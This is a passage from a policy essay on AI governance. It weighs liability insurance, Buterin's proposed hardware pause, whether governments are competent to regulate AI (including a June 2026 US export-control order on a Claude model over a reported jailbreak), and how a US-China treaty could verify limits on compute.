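Hanson reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. Worldwide enforcement would require countries to agree on roughly similar values of M and F, since developers could otherwise move to wherever the penalties were lowest. Countries' courts would also have to enforce one another's judgments, and countries would need a way to check that a foreign developer's insurance was real.

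Governments have done something like this for oil tankers. Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution, and any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance. Member countries must keep uninsured tankers out of their ports, whatever flag the ships fly. This gives shipowners a reason to comply even if their own governments never signed.

A similar agreement on AI could bar uninsured developers from selling in member countries. This would pressure companies that wanted foreign customers, but not secret laboratories or groups that gave their models away. The tanker treaty also limits what an owner has to pay, so copying it would not solve the problem of harms that exceed a firm's assets. The treaty doesn't cover warships either, and an AI treaty that similarly exempted militaries would leave out the actors Buterin worries about most.

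### Buterin's pause button

Buterin thinks that if superintelligent AI ever causes a disaster, a military will probably be responsible. He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and companies close to them, from any safety law. Even so, he wants to try liability first. He prefers to hold users liable, since they decide what an AI system does, and he thinks this would encourage companies to build tools that follow human instructions closely.

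He accepts that some users are too poor to pay or impossible to identify, so he would also hold deployers and developers liable. More unusually, he suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure their computers. But many of these owners couldn't pay either. If ten thousand hacked organisations split liability for $5 trillion of damage equally, each would owe $500 million, which would ruin most hospitals.

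If liability proved too weak, he would turn to a temporary cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's computing power. Governments could begin with simpler measures, such as registering AI hardware and verifying where it is. In the full version, chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running, so a refusal to sign would take effect within a week. Each machine would go online to collect the signatures, which the bodies could post on a public blockchain. Inspectors would check machines at random.

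Laptops and other consumer devices would keep working, which is one reason Buterin doesn't aim for a complete halt. He also thinks people would find having to go online every week so annoying that they would resist extending the system to consumer hardware. Because an authorisation covers all the equipped machines or none, a government could not easily exempt its military. He argues that a cut in computing power of this size could decide whether people managed to stop a runaway AI, since the quality of AI depends heavily on computing power.

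The cut would be possible only after most of the world's hardware had the chip. If total computing power doubled every year, all new machines carried the chip, and the old ones stayed in service, a refusal to sign could stop 90 percent of computing power after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6 years. If computing power tripled every year, these times would fall to about two and four years. Governments would therefore have to start building the system years before they needed it. Buterin expects it to place little burden on developers in the meantime.

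He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He would use the time gained to build defences against cyberattacks, pandemics and manipulation. He says a year of work in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for that figure, though much of the value of a short pause depends on it.

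He also doesn't say what would prove that liability is too weak. He already accepts that lawsuits can't restrain militaries and that some users could never pay, yet he still puts liability first, so these weaknesses are evidently not enough for him. A bankrupt developer and millions of uncompensated victims would surely be enough, but a pause would then come too late for those victims. Stronger evidence that AI is very dangerous and that superintelligence may be five years away might persuade him sooner, since he offers both strategies for a world where those things are true.

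### What Buterin said in late 2026

Buterin continued to support the idea of an emergency cut for at least a year. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2025) reported that Buterin preferred it to Senator Sanders's proposed halt on building large data centres. By 8 November 2026 he had become more favourable to slower construction. Voters in ten American states had just decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, many of which would restrict construction. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reported that Buterin wrote that a slowdown in the growth of computing power "seems quite net good".

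Buterin said he could make this case without any "doomer arguments". He argued that better algorithms would let existing data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two, and that the world needed the extra time to strengthen its defences. Science would lose much less than a year for each year that AI slowed down, he argued, because AI is not the only limit on research. His argument does not depend on liability law having failed. He now accepts a mild restraint on weaker grounds than he requires for the pause, but the ballot measures were local and did not commit any government to anything abroad.

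In *Contra Scott on SURA*, posted on 28 November, Buterin (2026) discusses who should control a pause. He is answering *Against SURA*, in which Alexander (2026) prefers a worldwide pause but wants a backup, called Plan C, in case governments can't agree on one. Under Plan C, the AI companies that care most about safety would get as far ahead as they could, then stop together and use their lead to make their systems safe. They would release superintelligent AI just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin replies that this is effectively the same as a nationalist race for dominance, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He appeals to the moral rule that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

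That objection isn't about whether lawsuits work, so it doesn't show when he would give up on liability. It does confirm that he could accept a pause that binds the leading companies along with everyone else, as his three signatures would, but not one in which a few of those companies decide for everyone when to stop and restart. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would keep parts of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) in different jurisdictions. Like the signatures, this would make it harder for one organisation to control everything.

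The post also makes his original condition harder to interpret. He claims only medium confidence in his argument and says that anyone who is surer about where AI is heading must be "totally crazy". If being convinced that liability is too weak required certainty, he would never build the pause button. He must have a lower standard in mind, but he has not said what it is.

His sympathy for companies that publish their models' weights could bring the condition closer. Deployer liability doesn't work for open models, but in 2025 he thought this was manageable because the most powerful systems would probably be closed. If open models caught up, anyone could run a dangerous one privately, with no deployer to sue. Liability would then be weaker for the most powerful systems, where he had counted on it, and by his own reasoning he should favour the hardware pause sooner.

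## Proof that governments can be trusted with the power

Buterin's three signatories could stop the world's AI hardware but not choose who uses it. Many libertarians distrust governments more broadly. They could accept that AI is dangerous and that lawsuits won't deter the worst harms, and still oppose a rule because they expect officials to use it badly. Their objection implies a competence condition, under which they would accept a rule once governments had shown they could handle the power it gives them.

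The condition has three parts. Officials have to understand the technology well enough to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. Their incentives have to lead them to use the power for safety rather than to reward friends or punish critics. And the power has to stay within limits, so that a later government can't use it for another purpose. A government can meet one part and fail the others. For example, military engineers may understand AI very well but want it for weapons, and a well-meaning regulator may ban the wrong model.

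### Motives, knowledge and capture

Public choice economics, which explains government decisions by the incentives of officials, voters and lobbies, gives libertarians a reason to expect bad rules even from decent people. Suppose a licensing law costs 100 million users $5 a year each, and earns ten established companies $20 million a year each by keeping out new rivals. Users lose $500 million a year and the companies gain only $200 million. But the law may well pass and last, because no user will spend an afternoon fighting over $5, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage in this way.

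In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to existential risk, arguing that politicians care mostly about what happens within their borders and before their terms end, whereas the danger is global and may lie years away. A reader, cousin_it, objected that companies care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that even a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. A politician whose term is about to end has no such incentive.

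The example works when the owner bears the harm. The same farmer could let fertiliser run into a neighbour's river without lowering the farm's price, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would likewise fall on other people. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways" and asks whether we can rely on government to improve them.

The economist John Cochrane doubts officials' knowledge as well as their motives. He argues that regulators failed to foresee how earlier inventions, from the printing press to the internet, would change society, and that AI regulators would do no better and would also be open to regulatory capture. He would rely on competition and the rule of law instead, and he thinks rules about what AI may communicate could amount to censorship. However, his examples concern broad social effects, which are much harder to predict than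 a specific misuse, such as using a model to help make pathogens.

In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that regulation often goes badly, but compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued that the strictest regulation could itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe.

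Their disagreement depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose regulation is like an operation that kills 5 percent of patients and halves the disease's death rate among the rest. The operation would reduce the total risk to 43 percent for someone with an 80 percent chance of dying from the disease, but only to 9.75 percent for someone with a 10 percent chance. People who think AI will probably kill everyone can therefore reasonably accept a much less competent government than people who think it probably won't.

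### Cowen's case for a little interference

In *A simple model of AI governance*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts the government, whichever administration is in office. But he expects a federal government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing." So he wants permanent, limited government interference that makes AI somewhat safer and keeps officials satisfied.

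Unlike most of the skeptics, Cowen accepts some rules because he distrusts the state. He doesn't ask the government to prove its competence first.

For illustration, suppose that a government with no say has a 30 percent chance of seizing the industry, and that a seizure would do 100 units of damage. The expected loss is 30. If light oversight does 5 units of damage and cuts the chance of a seizure to 10 percent, the total expected loss falls to 15. If it cuts the chance only to 27 percent, the total rises to 32, which is worse than having no oversight. The argument therefore depends on whether a little control satisfies officials or gets them used to having more. Cowen offers no evidence on this, and public-choice economists usually expect agencies to seek more power over time.

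In Hyperdimensional, Ball adopts Cowen's formula to support his advice to give the state a narrow role before it takes a wide one. He complains that most libertarians who fear a state monopoly on AI simply deny that AI poses catastrophic risks, which at best delays the state.

In a 2025 paper, Ball described in more detail the private institutions he wants between the state and the laboratories. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A private body might attract better engineers than a government agency, and it can't use the police to enforce its decisions.

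But a certifier that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad ones. Under Ball's scheme, the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, but officials would first have to recognise the leniency, so the scheme still needs some officials who understand AI.

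### Eighteen days of export controls

In June 2026 the US government gave skeptics a real case to judge. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* (2026), Mythos 5 itself lacked these safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it.

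At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable's release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company, which others identified as Amazon, had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards.

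On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the department ended the controls on 30 June. They had lasted eighteen days. By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers that it said blocked the technique 99.9 percent of the time. CyberScoop reported that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the classifiers, and that Anthropic expected them to flag harmless coding requests more often.

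Lutnick relied on two legal powers. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation covers a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

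It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

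Whether the officials understood the technology depends on facts that the two sides dispute. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, replied that a credible partner considered the jailbreak serious and that a failure of Fable's safeguards would give the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, and it had itself said publicly that Mythos was dangerous. But in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, thezvi observes that it was unclear what officials wanted. Anthropic could fix one jailbreak quickly, but no developer could promise there would never be another.

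The evidence about incentives is just as mixed. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The controls on Anthropic therefore look like the result of a grudge, but Sacks denied any connection and said the administration would lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem, which is roughly what happened.

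The government did worst on limits, regardless of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing for the most advanced models. Lutnick then imposed a licence on one company and published no criteria that other companies could use to judge whether they were next. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, thought that even after Lutnick lifted the controls, the country effectively still had a licensing regime, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went.

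### What the skeptics concluded

Thierer called the order "truly outrageous", although he thought Anthropic had invited it by asking for controls on advanced models. He and Neil Chilson argue in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the order was worse than a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which would at least have known procedures. They urge Congress to pass a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

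This request is less of a change for people who oppose licensing than it seems, because Thierer was already asking Congress in 2025 for a federal law to override state rules. The Fable order gave him a new reason to want one, because the government had intervened without a statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private, one-off orders. If so, the episode supports Cowen's prediction about what a government does when it has no regular way to intervene.

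The episode doesn't show that a regular procedure would have been enough. The executive order had just created a voluntary process for officials and developers to work together, and Lutnick acted anyway. Cowen could say that voluntary cooperation didn't make officials feel in control. Chilson and Thierer worry more about the precedent. They suspect that Anthropic will propose formal licensing as the replacement, which would turn a brief seizure of power into a permanent one. Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, also disliked the order and warned in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that such moves could cripple AI progress in the US and elsewhere.

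The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) drew a more radical lesson in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, concluding that only open and decentralised AI can be safe. But a badly run restriction on a closed model is not evidence that open models are safe. Kahn notes that users can easily remove the classifiers from an open model, and that somebody with its weights can always find a jailbreak.

Ball accused Andreessen of calling the controls "based", internet slang for admirable, because they hurt people he disliked. If Ball is right, Andreessen's objection to government power depends on who suffers from it, and making officials more competent would not change that.

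Supporters of a pause also disagreed about the order. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, called its execution a "clown show" but welcomed proof that a government could stop a model at all. The order proved that within hours, but the skeptics had never doubted that the government had this power. It did not show whether officials could use the power well.

### Proof before power

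Requiring governments to prove they can use a power well before they receive it can become circular. If they can prove this only by using the power, they can never receive it. A skeptic who accepts only a record of using that same power is in effect rejecting it on principle.

The Fable order partly breaks the circle, because the government used the power without waiting for permission. But the resulting record is one-sided, because overreach is evidence against the government and hardly anyone credits it for restraint. An improvised order is also weak evidence of how the same officials would behave under a law with published standards.

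A fair test of a regulator would take a long time. Even an agency that never made a mistake would have to review 59 new models before we could be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in twenty, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. At twelve reviews a year, that would take almost five years. We would also miss some errors, because when an agency blocks a model, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have done harm.

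A skeptic who wants the condition to be achievable therefore has to accept partial proof, much as an airline accepts simulator hours from a new pilot. Government testing institutes already provide some. According to thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute had found the most important jailbreak of Fable so far, so some officials understand these systems. But the institute's staff only test and advise, so their record doesn't show how they would use the power to ban a model, or whether ministers with that power would listen to them. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the release, but the two sides were still disputing them within days.

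Pilot schemes could also test incentives and limits. A legislature could give an agency authority to delay the release of a few models for two years, require it to publish its reasons, and let the authority lapse unless lawmakers voted to renew it. But lawmakers often renew such powers. The Patriot Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire in 2005, and Congress then made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date would reassure a skeptic more if renewal required a favourable report from someone outside the agency.

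Courts could provide the best evidence that government power has limits, because a judge who strikes down an abuse shows that somebody can stop the government. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the Fable order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority. The department ended the controls a week later. When officials withdraw an order before a judge rules, the company gets its product back, but nobody learns whether the order was legal, and officials can try again. American judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, so even a ruling in the government's favour would be weak proof that it had acted well.

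### Simple limits need more coercion

Some people accept most of the public-choice argument and still favour a pause, because a simple limit needs less competence than detailed regulation. Suppose a regulator has to make twenty technical judgments about each model and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all twenty right for only 36 percent of models. An official enforcing a cap on computing power only has to judge whether a developer exceeded it. Kokotajlo adds that companies would find a pause harder to capture than a more complicated rule. Verdon's preference for very simple top-down controls rests on a similar view of what governments can know.

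The usual counterargument is that a simple limit requires more coercion. It can't separate dangerous projects from harmless ones, so it also stops people who have done nothing dangerous, and they have every reason to evade it. For example, the Fable order's rule, "no foreign nationals," is so simple that an official could write it without knowing anything about AI. But as the R Street Institute explains, users don't state their nationality when they sign up, they can disguise their location, and an American can pass a model's answers to anyone. Anthropic could obey the rule only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

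A simple limit therefore requires less understanding from officials but stronger checks on their power. How strong those checks must be depends on how many people can break the rule. If only a dozen companies can train a system above the cap, inspectors can watch those companies and leave everyone else alone. If cheaper methods let thousands of groups do it, enforcement would reach into ordinary businesses and universities, where skeptics fear it most. A simple limit also has to apply to everyone. Kokotajlo worries about a selective pause that would spare the largest laboratories, the ones he most wants to stop.

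### Whose standard a government could meet

Cowen doesn't name a government track record that would satisfy him. He says a better administration wouldn't satisfy him either, because he trusts companies more than any administration. Ball likewise relies on institutions that would restrain the state, so he doesn't need officials to earn his trust.

The most usable standard comes from the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), which judges the Fable order by three tests: people must know the rules that apply to them, they must know them early enough to comply, and officials must act only where they have clear authority. Frazier finds the order failed the first two and probably the third. He adds that officials should treat like cases alike. A legislature could, within a year, write a law that met all these tests, without waiting for anyone to build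 up a record.

But Frazier's tests, like Chilson and Thierer's demands, mainly cover the third part of competence. Officials could publish a clear and lawful rule in advance, apply it equally to every company, and still ban the wrong models because they misunderstood what a jailbreak is. Meeting his tests would remove a strong objection to regulation, but it wouldn't show that the rule made anyone safer.

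His standard also applies only within the United States. A statute from Congress would restrain American officials but would not commit the country to anything abroad, and neither Frazier nor Thierer treats the Fable order as a reason for a treaty. Other governments have more reason to want one, since the order cut off both allies and rivals without warning. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility in US policy undercuts global safety and governance. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball said the order showed the government had lost interest in its plan to export American AI.

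A modest agreement could extend Frazier's tests across borders by having governments promise to notify one another and publish their reasons before they cut off foreign users of a model. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a larger, American-led system in which at least Western countries would adopt shared safety standards in return for access to the technology. Any country that joined would have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain, and the eighteen days in June gave other countries little reason for that trust.

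## A treaty that rivals obey without global surveillance

A treaty between the United States and China would have to work even if neither trusted the other. In his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, Thierer gives four reasons to doubt that one could: rivals won't sign, those who sign will cheat, governments can't track computing as they track uranium, and a scheme strict enough to work would need mass surveillance. These objections suggest that he would want a treaty that rivals obey and that governments can enforce without spying on everybody, though he never promises to support one.

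### Why rivals might refuse

Thierer points out that in March 2023, on the day campaigners published an open letter asking for a pause, the British government announced a plan to speed up its AI industry. It had just set aside £900 million for computing power. He also notes that more than thirty countries, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against land mines despite a worldwide campaign. Russia has said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel oppose one too.

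These cases show that military powers won't give up a useful weapon while their enemies keep it. The mine treaty required its members to do that, whether or not their enemies had joined. Under a joint limit on AI, each country would hold back only as long as the other did.

Whether such a limit could last depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a government values a world where both sides obey at 3, a world where both race at 1, and racing alone at 4. If the other side detects the cheating in time, the race resumes. With a probability of detection p, cheating is worth

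1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p,

which is less than 3 if p is above one-third. If racing alone were worth 10, p would have to exceed 78 percent. A government that expects AI to bring permanent dominance is therefore hard to deter, while one that fears losing control of its own system has less to gain from cheating and needs less watching.

### What the record of cheating shows

Biological weapons are Thierer's best example. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq ignored the convention too. But the convention has no inspectors, and Thierer notes that it lacks a real enforcement mechanism. The Soviet programme shows how unreliable a promise is when nobody checks it, which supports inspections as much as it supports the case against treaties.

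The nuclear record is more mixed. Treaties commit all but ten countries to not acquiring nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker 2023), which Thierer cites. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors take measurements, check the layout of buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. Thierer lists the failures: North Korea left the main treaty in 2003, and in early 2023 inspectors found traces of near-weapons-grade material in Iran and reported 2.5 tons of uranium missing in Libya.

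The Iranian and Libyan cases partly support inspections, since inspectors made the discoveries. But discovery did not make Iran stop, so a treaty also needs a penalty that cheats would fear. Thierer grants that the world's nuclear weapons fell from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. He says it's impossible to tell how much of the world's luck came from treaties and how much from the expense of making the weapons.

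Treaties can also collapse when nobody has cheated. Better monitoring would not have saved the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### From home computers to data centres

Thierer argues that AI is harder to control than uranium because people can do AI research at home on "standard consumer hardware." His source is a 2016 article. He also quotes a Brookings scholar who wrote in 2023 that data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses.

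The claim about home computers is badly out of date for training the largest models. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 specialised Nvidia chips, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A high-end gaming card might manage 6.6 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, so it would need

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 18,000 years.

Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that most AI chips now sit in data centres that are the size of small cities and use the output of entire power plants. Only a few companies design the chips, and only a few factories can make them. Building a leading model has come to resemble enriching uranium more than Thierer expected, because it requires rare equipment in buildings that are hard to hide.

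His argument still works for models that already exist. Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone could download the model trained on those 16,000 chips. In July 2026, Pethokoukis wrote in his newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* that Kimi K3, a soon to be freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at least roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before.

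Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills 500 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 21 gaming graphics cards. A small company or a criminal gang could afford that. A treaty that limits who trains new models therefore could not stop people from running those already released. To keep dangerous models from spreading, governments would also have to agree on which weights developers may publish, and many accelerationists would object to that more than to a cap on training.

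The hardware needed for training may also shrink. Alexander concedes that once a university department's equipment is enough to train a dangerous AI, countries that distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Thierer's premise is wrong about the largest models today but could become right later.

### What inspectors would see

Thierer argues against global surveillance in reply to Bostrom, who has suggested worldwide preventive policing against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Thierer doubts that the United Nations could persuade every government to accept a "worldwide panopticon", or that it could monitor every place where people do risky research. He expects scientists to avoid useful work, including work on safety, if officials are watching them and might leak their secrets. He also warns that the system could be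 used for repression.

Like any cap on computing power, this one lets inspectors leave most people alone as long as few organisations have the hardware to break it. The growth of data centres has therefore weakened Thierer's arguments about both surveillance and tracking.

Researchers have proposed several independent ways to check what a data centre is doing. Some are technical, such as security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them and sensors that measure power use. Others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and reruns of declared work.

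An operator declares what its chips did and keeps records of each stage. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen stages on their own machines and compare the results. If 1 percent of the declared stages are false and inspectors rerun 300, they have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false stage (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This method can expose false declarations, but it can't find undeclared data centres.

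The methods differ greatly in what they would reveal about private users.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What they could learn about users |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip locations | Who has the chips, and where | Who bought large numbers of chips |
| Power and heat sensors | How hard the chips are working | When the service is busy |
| Taps on the cables between chips | How much data the chips exchange | The content of messages, if inspectors can read the data |
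| Rerunning declared work | The program and the data it used | Users' questions and documents, if the sample includes them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Whatever employees have seen |

Sensors might be enough to enforce a simple rule, such as a ban on large training runs. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, while answering users' questions mostly involves small groups of chips working separately. Inspectors could limit the capacity of the connections between groups, which would make large training runs impractical without anyone reading users' questions. To enforce a rule about what a model may learn or do, inspectors would have to examine the computing work much more closely. They could rerun it inside a sealed facility that reports only a pass or a fail, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

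Some of the technology for such a treaty already works. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a message to the chip and its reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, unless someone steals the secret key that identifies it.

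The full system doesn't exist yet. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring equipment, expects it to take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a tradeoff between transparency and security among the challenges, because equipment that lets a rival check compliance may also help it steal secrets. It also lists the difficulty of proving a negative. A government can show inspectors what it is doing with a thousand chips far more easily than it can show that it has no others.

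### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, worked out a possible treaty in detail in *AI 2040*. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the aim is to slow superintelligence because the researchers don't think people can prevent it altogether.

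In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries begin by declaring their computing hardware and pausing all new training runs. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country may audit. Training later resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and the two governments to let each other see all AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the heart of the plan because the two governments would use it to decide what to regulate.

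According to Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, a training run that would take three months on all of them would take almost 17 years on the hidden ones. But if better algorithms tripled the efficiency of training every year, the same run, started three years later, would take about seven months on the hidden chips.

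The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming it doesn't find a drastically better method. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such leaps are rare, and people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success. But total transparency would also help a cheat, who could use every method that honest companies published.

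Libertarians might accept the first stages of Plan A, since auditors would inspect data centres rather than homes, but the later stages are harder to accept. Once AI begins to transform industry, the countries would agree to confine the resulting growth to special economic zones, which all of them would monitor heavily. Alexander also admits that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a few decades.

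The draft treaty goes further by restricting research as well as chips. Under Article IX, the treaty's agency would place auditors inside selected organisations, including some that used to do AI research, and would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Even with that confidentiality, the arrangement is very close to what Thierer fears, which is officials watching scientists to make sure they don't discover the wrong thing.

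Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each side would be better off joining even if it expected the other to cheat. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* counters that both sides would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. It adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change.

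The same problem affects the decision to join. Alexander thinks China might agree partly because it is losing the race and the deal would give it a tie. But that gives the United States a reason to refuse. The scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that the United States makes only good decisions.

### Pethokoukis's objection

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that one absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario. His newsletter's summary of the essay shows that he objects to the scenario's economics. He doesn't object to the technology, since he thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. In the scenario, the American economy grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. Rodriguez and Cox describe even lower employment, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

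An economy that doubles every year for five years becomes 32 times as large. Pethokoukis thinks the public would never tolerate so much disruption, and notes that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. He is probably right that politics would slow growth well before it reached 100 percent a year.

Inspectors can count chips just as well in an economy that grows by 2 percent, so slow growth wouldn't make the treaty absurd. But the growth forecast does affect whether anyone should sign. Alexander tells accelerationists that the slow path would still bring them cancer cures by 2035 and more growth than they expect from going fast. Without that growth, they would be giving up progress only for safety from a danger they doubt. Semafor reports that accelerationists had already dismissed the idea that superintelligence must destroy humanity. Alexander accepts that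 if AI is merely on course for some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis writes that America should already be talking with China about the day after human-level AI arrives. He also worries about falling behind, and in the newsletter that discussed Kimi K3 he complained that New York's one-year moratorium on the largest new data centres would delight the Chinese Communist Party. Because the moratorium restricts only the American side, his complaint doesn't apply to a limit that also binds China.

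### Lead first, rules later

Cowen's alternative is for the United States to gain a lead in AI first and then use it to enforce norms on everyone else. In a 2022 Bloomberg column that Thierer quotes, Cowen wrote that China, Russia and other rivals have no plans to stop developing new technology, so the United States has "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead of them".

His approach has the advantage that Washington can start without anyone's consent. But the early history of nuclear weapons suggests that a lead alone may not produce norms. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to hand atomic energy to an international authority and to give up its own weapons once controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. A durable agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968, after both rivals had built huge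 arsenals and shared an interest in stopping others from doing the same.

The United States may also be unable to dictate terms because its lead in AI could disappear within months. If Pethokoukis is right about Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model was only slightly behind the best American ones in the summer of 2026, and the company planned to give it away.

Enforcement could be dangerous as well. Thierer discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus probably made by the United States and Israel that damaged Iran's uranium plants. It seemed to delay Iran for a time, but Iran later resumed its progress, and the virus also infected computers elsewhere. He fears that governments will use similar sabotage against one another's AI and that this could lead to wider conflict. A leading country that wanted to avoid sabotage would need to know what its rivals were building, so it would need inspectors too. China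 would have less reason to admit them under American rules than under a deal between equals.

Cowen's approach could accommodate a treaty like the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the leading powers keep weapons that other members may not acquire. It is much harder to reconcile with Plan A, under which America would stop while it is ahead.

### The fear of a world state

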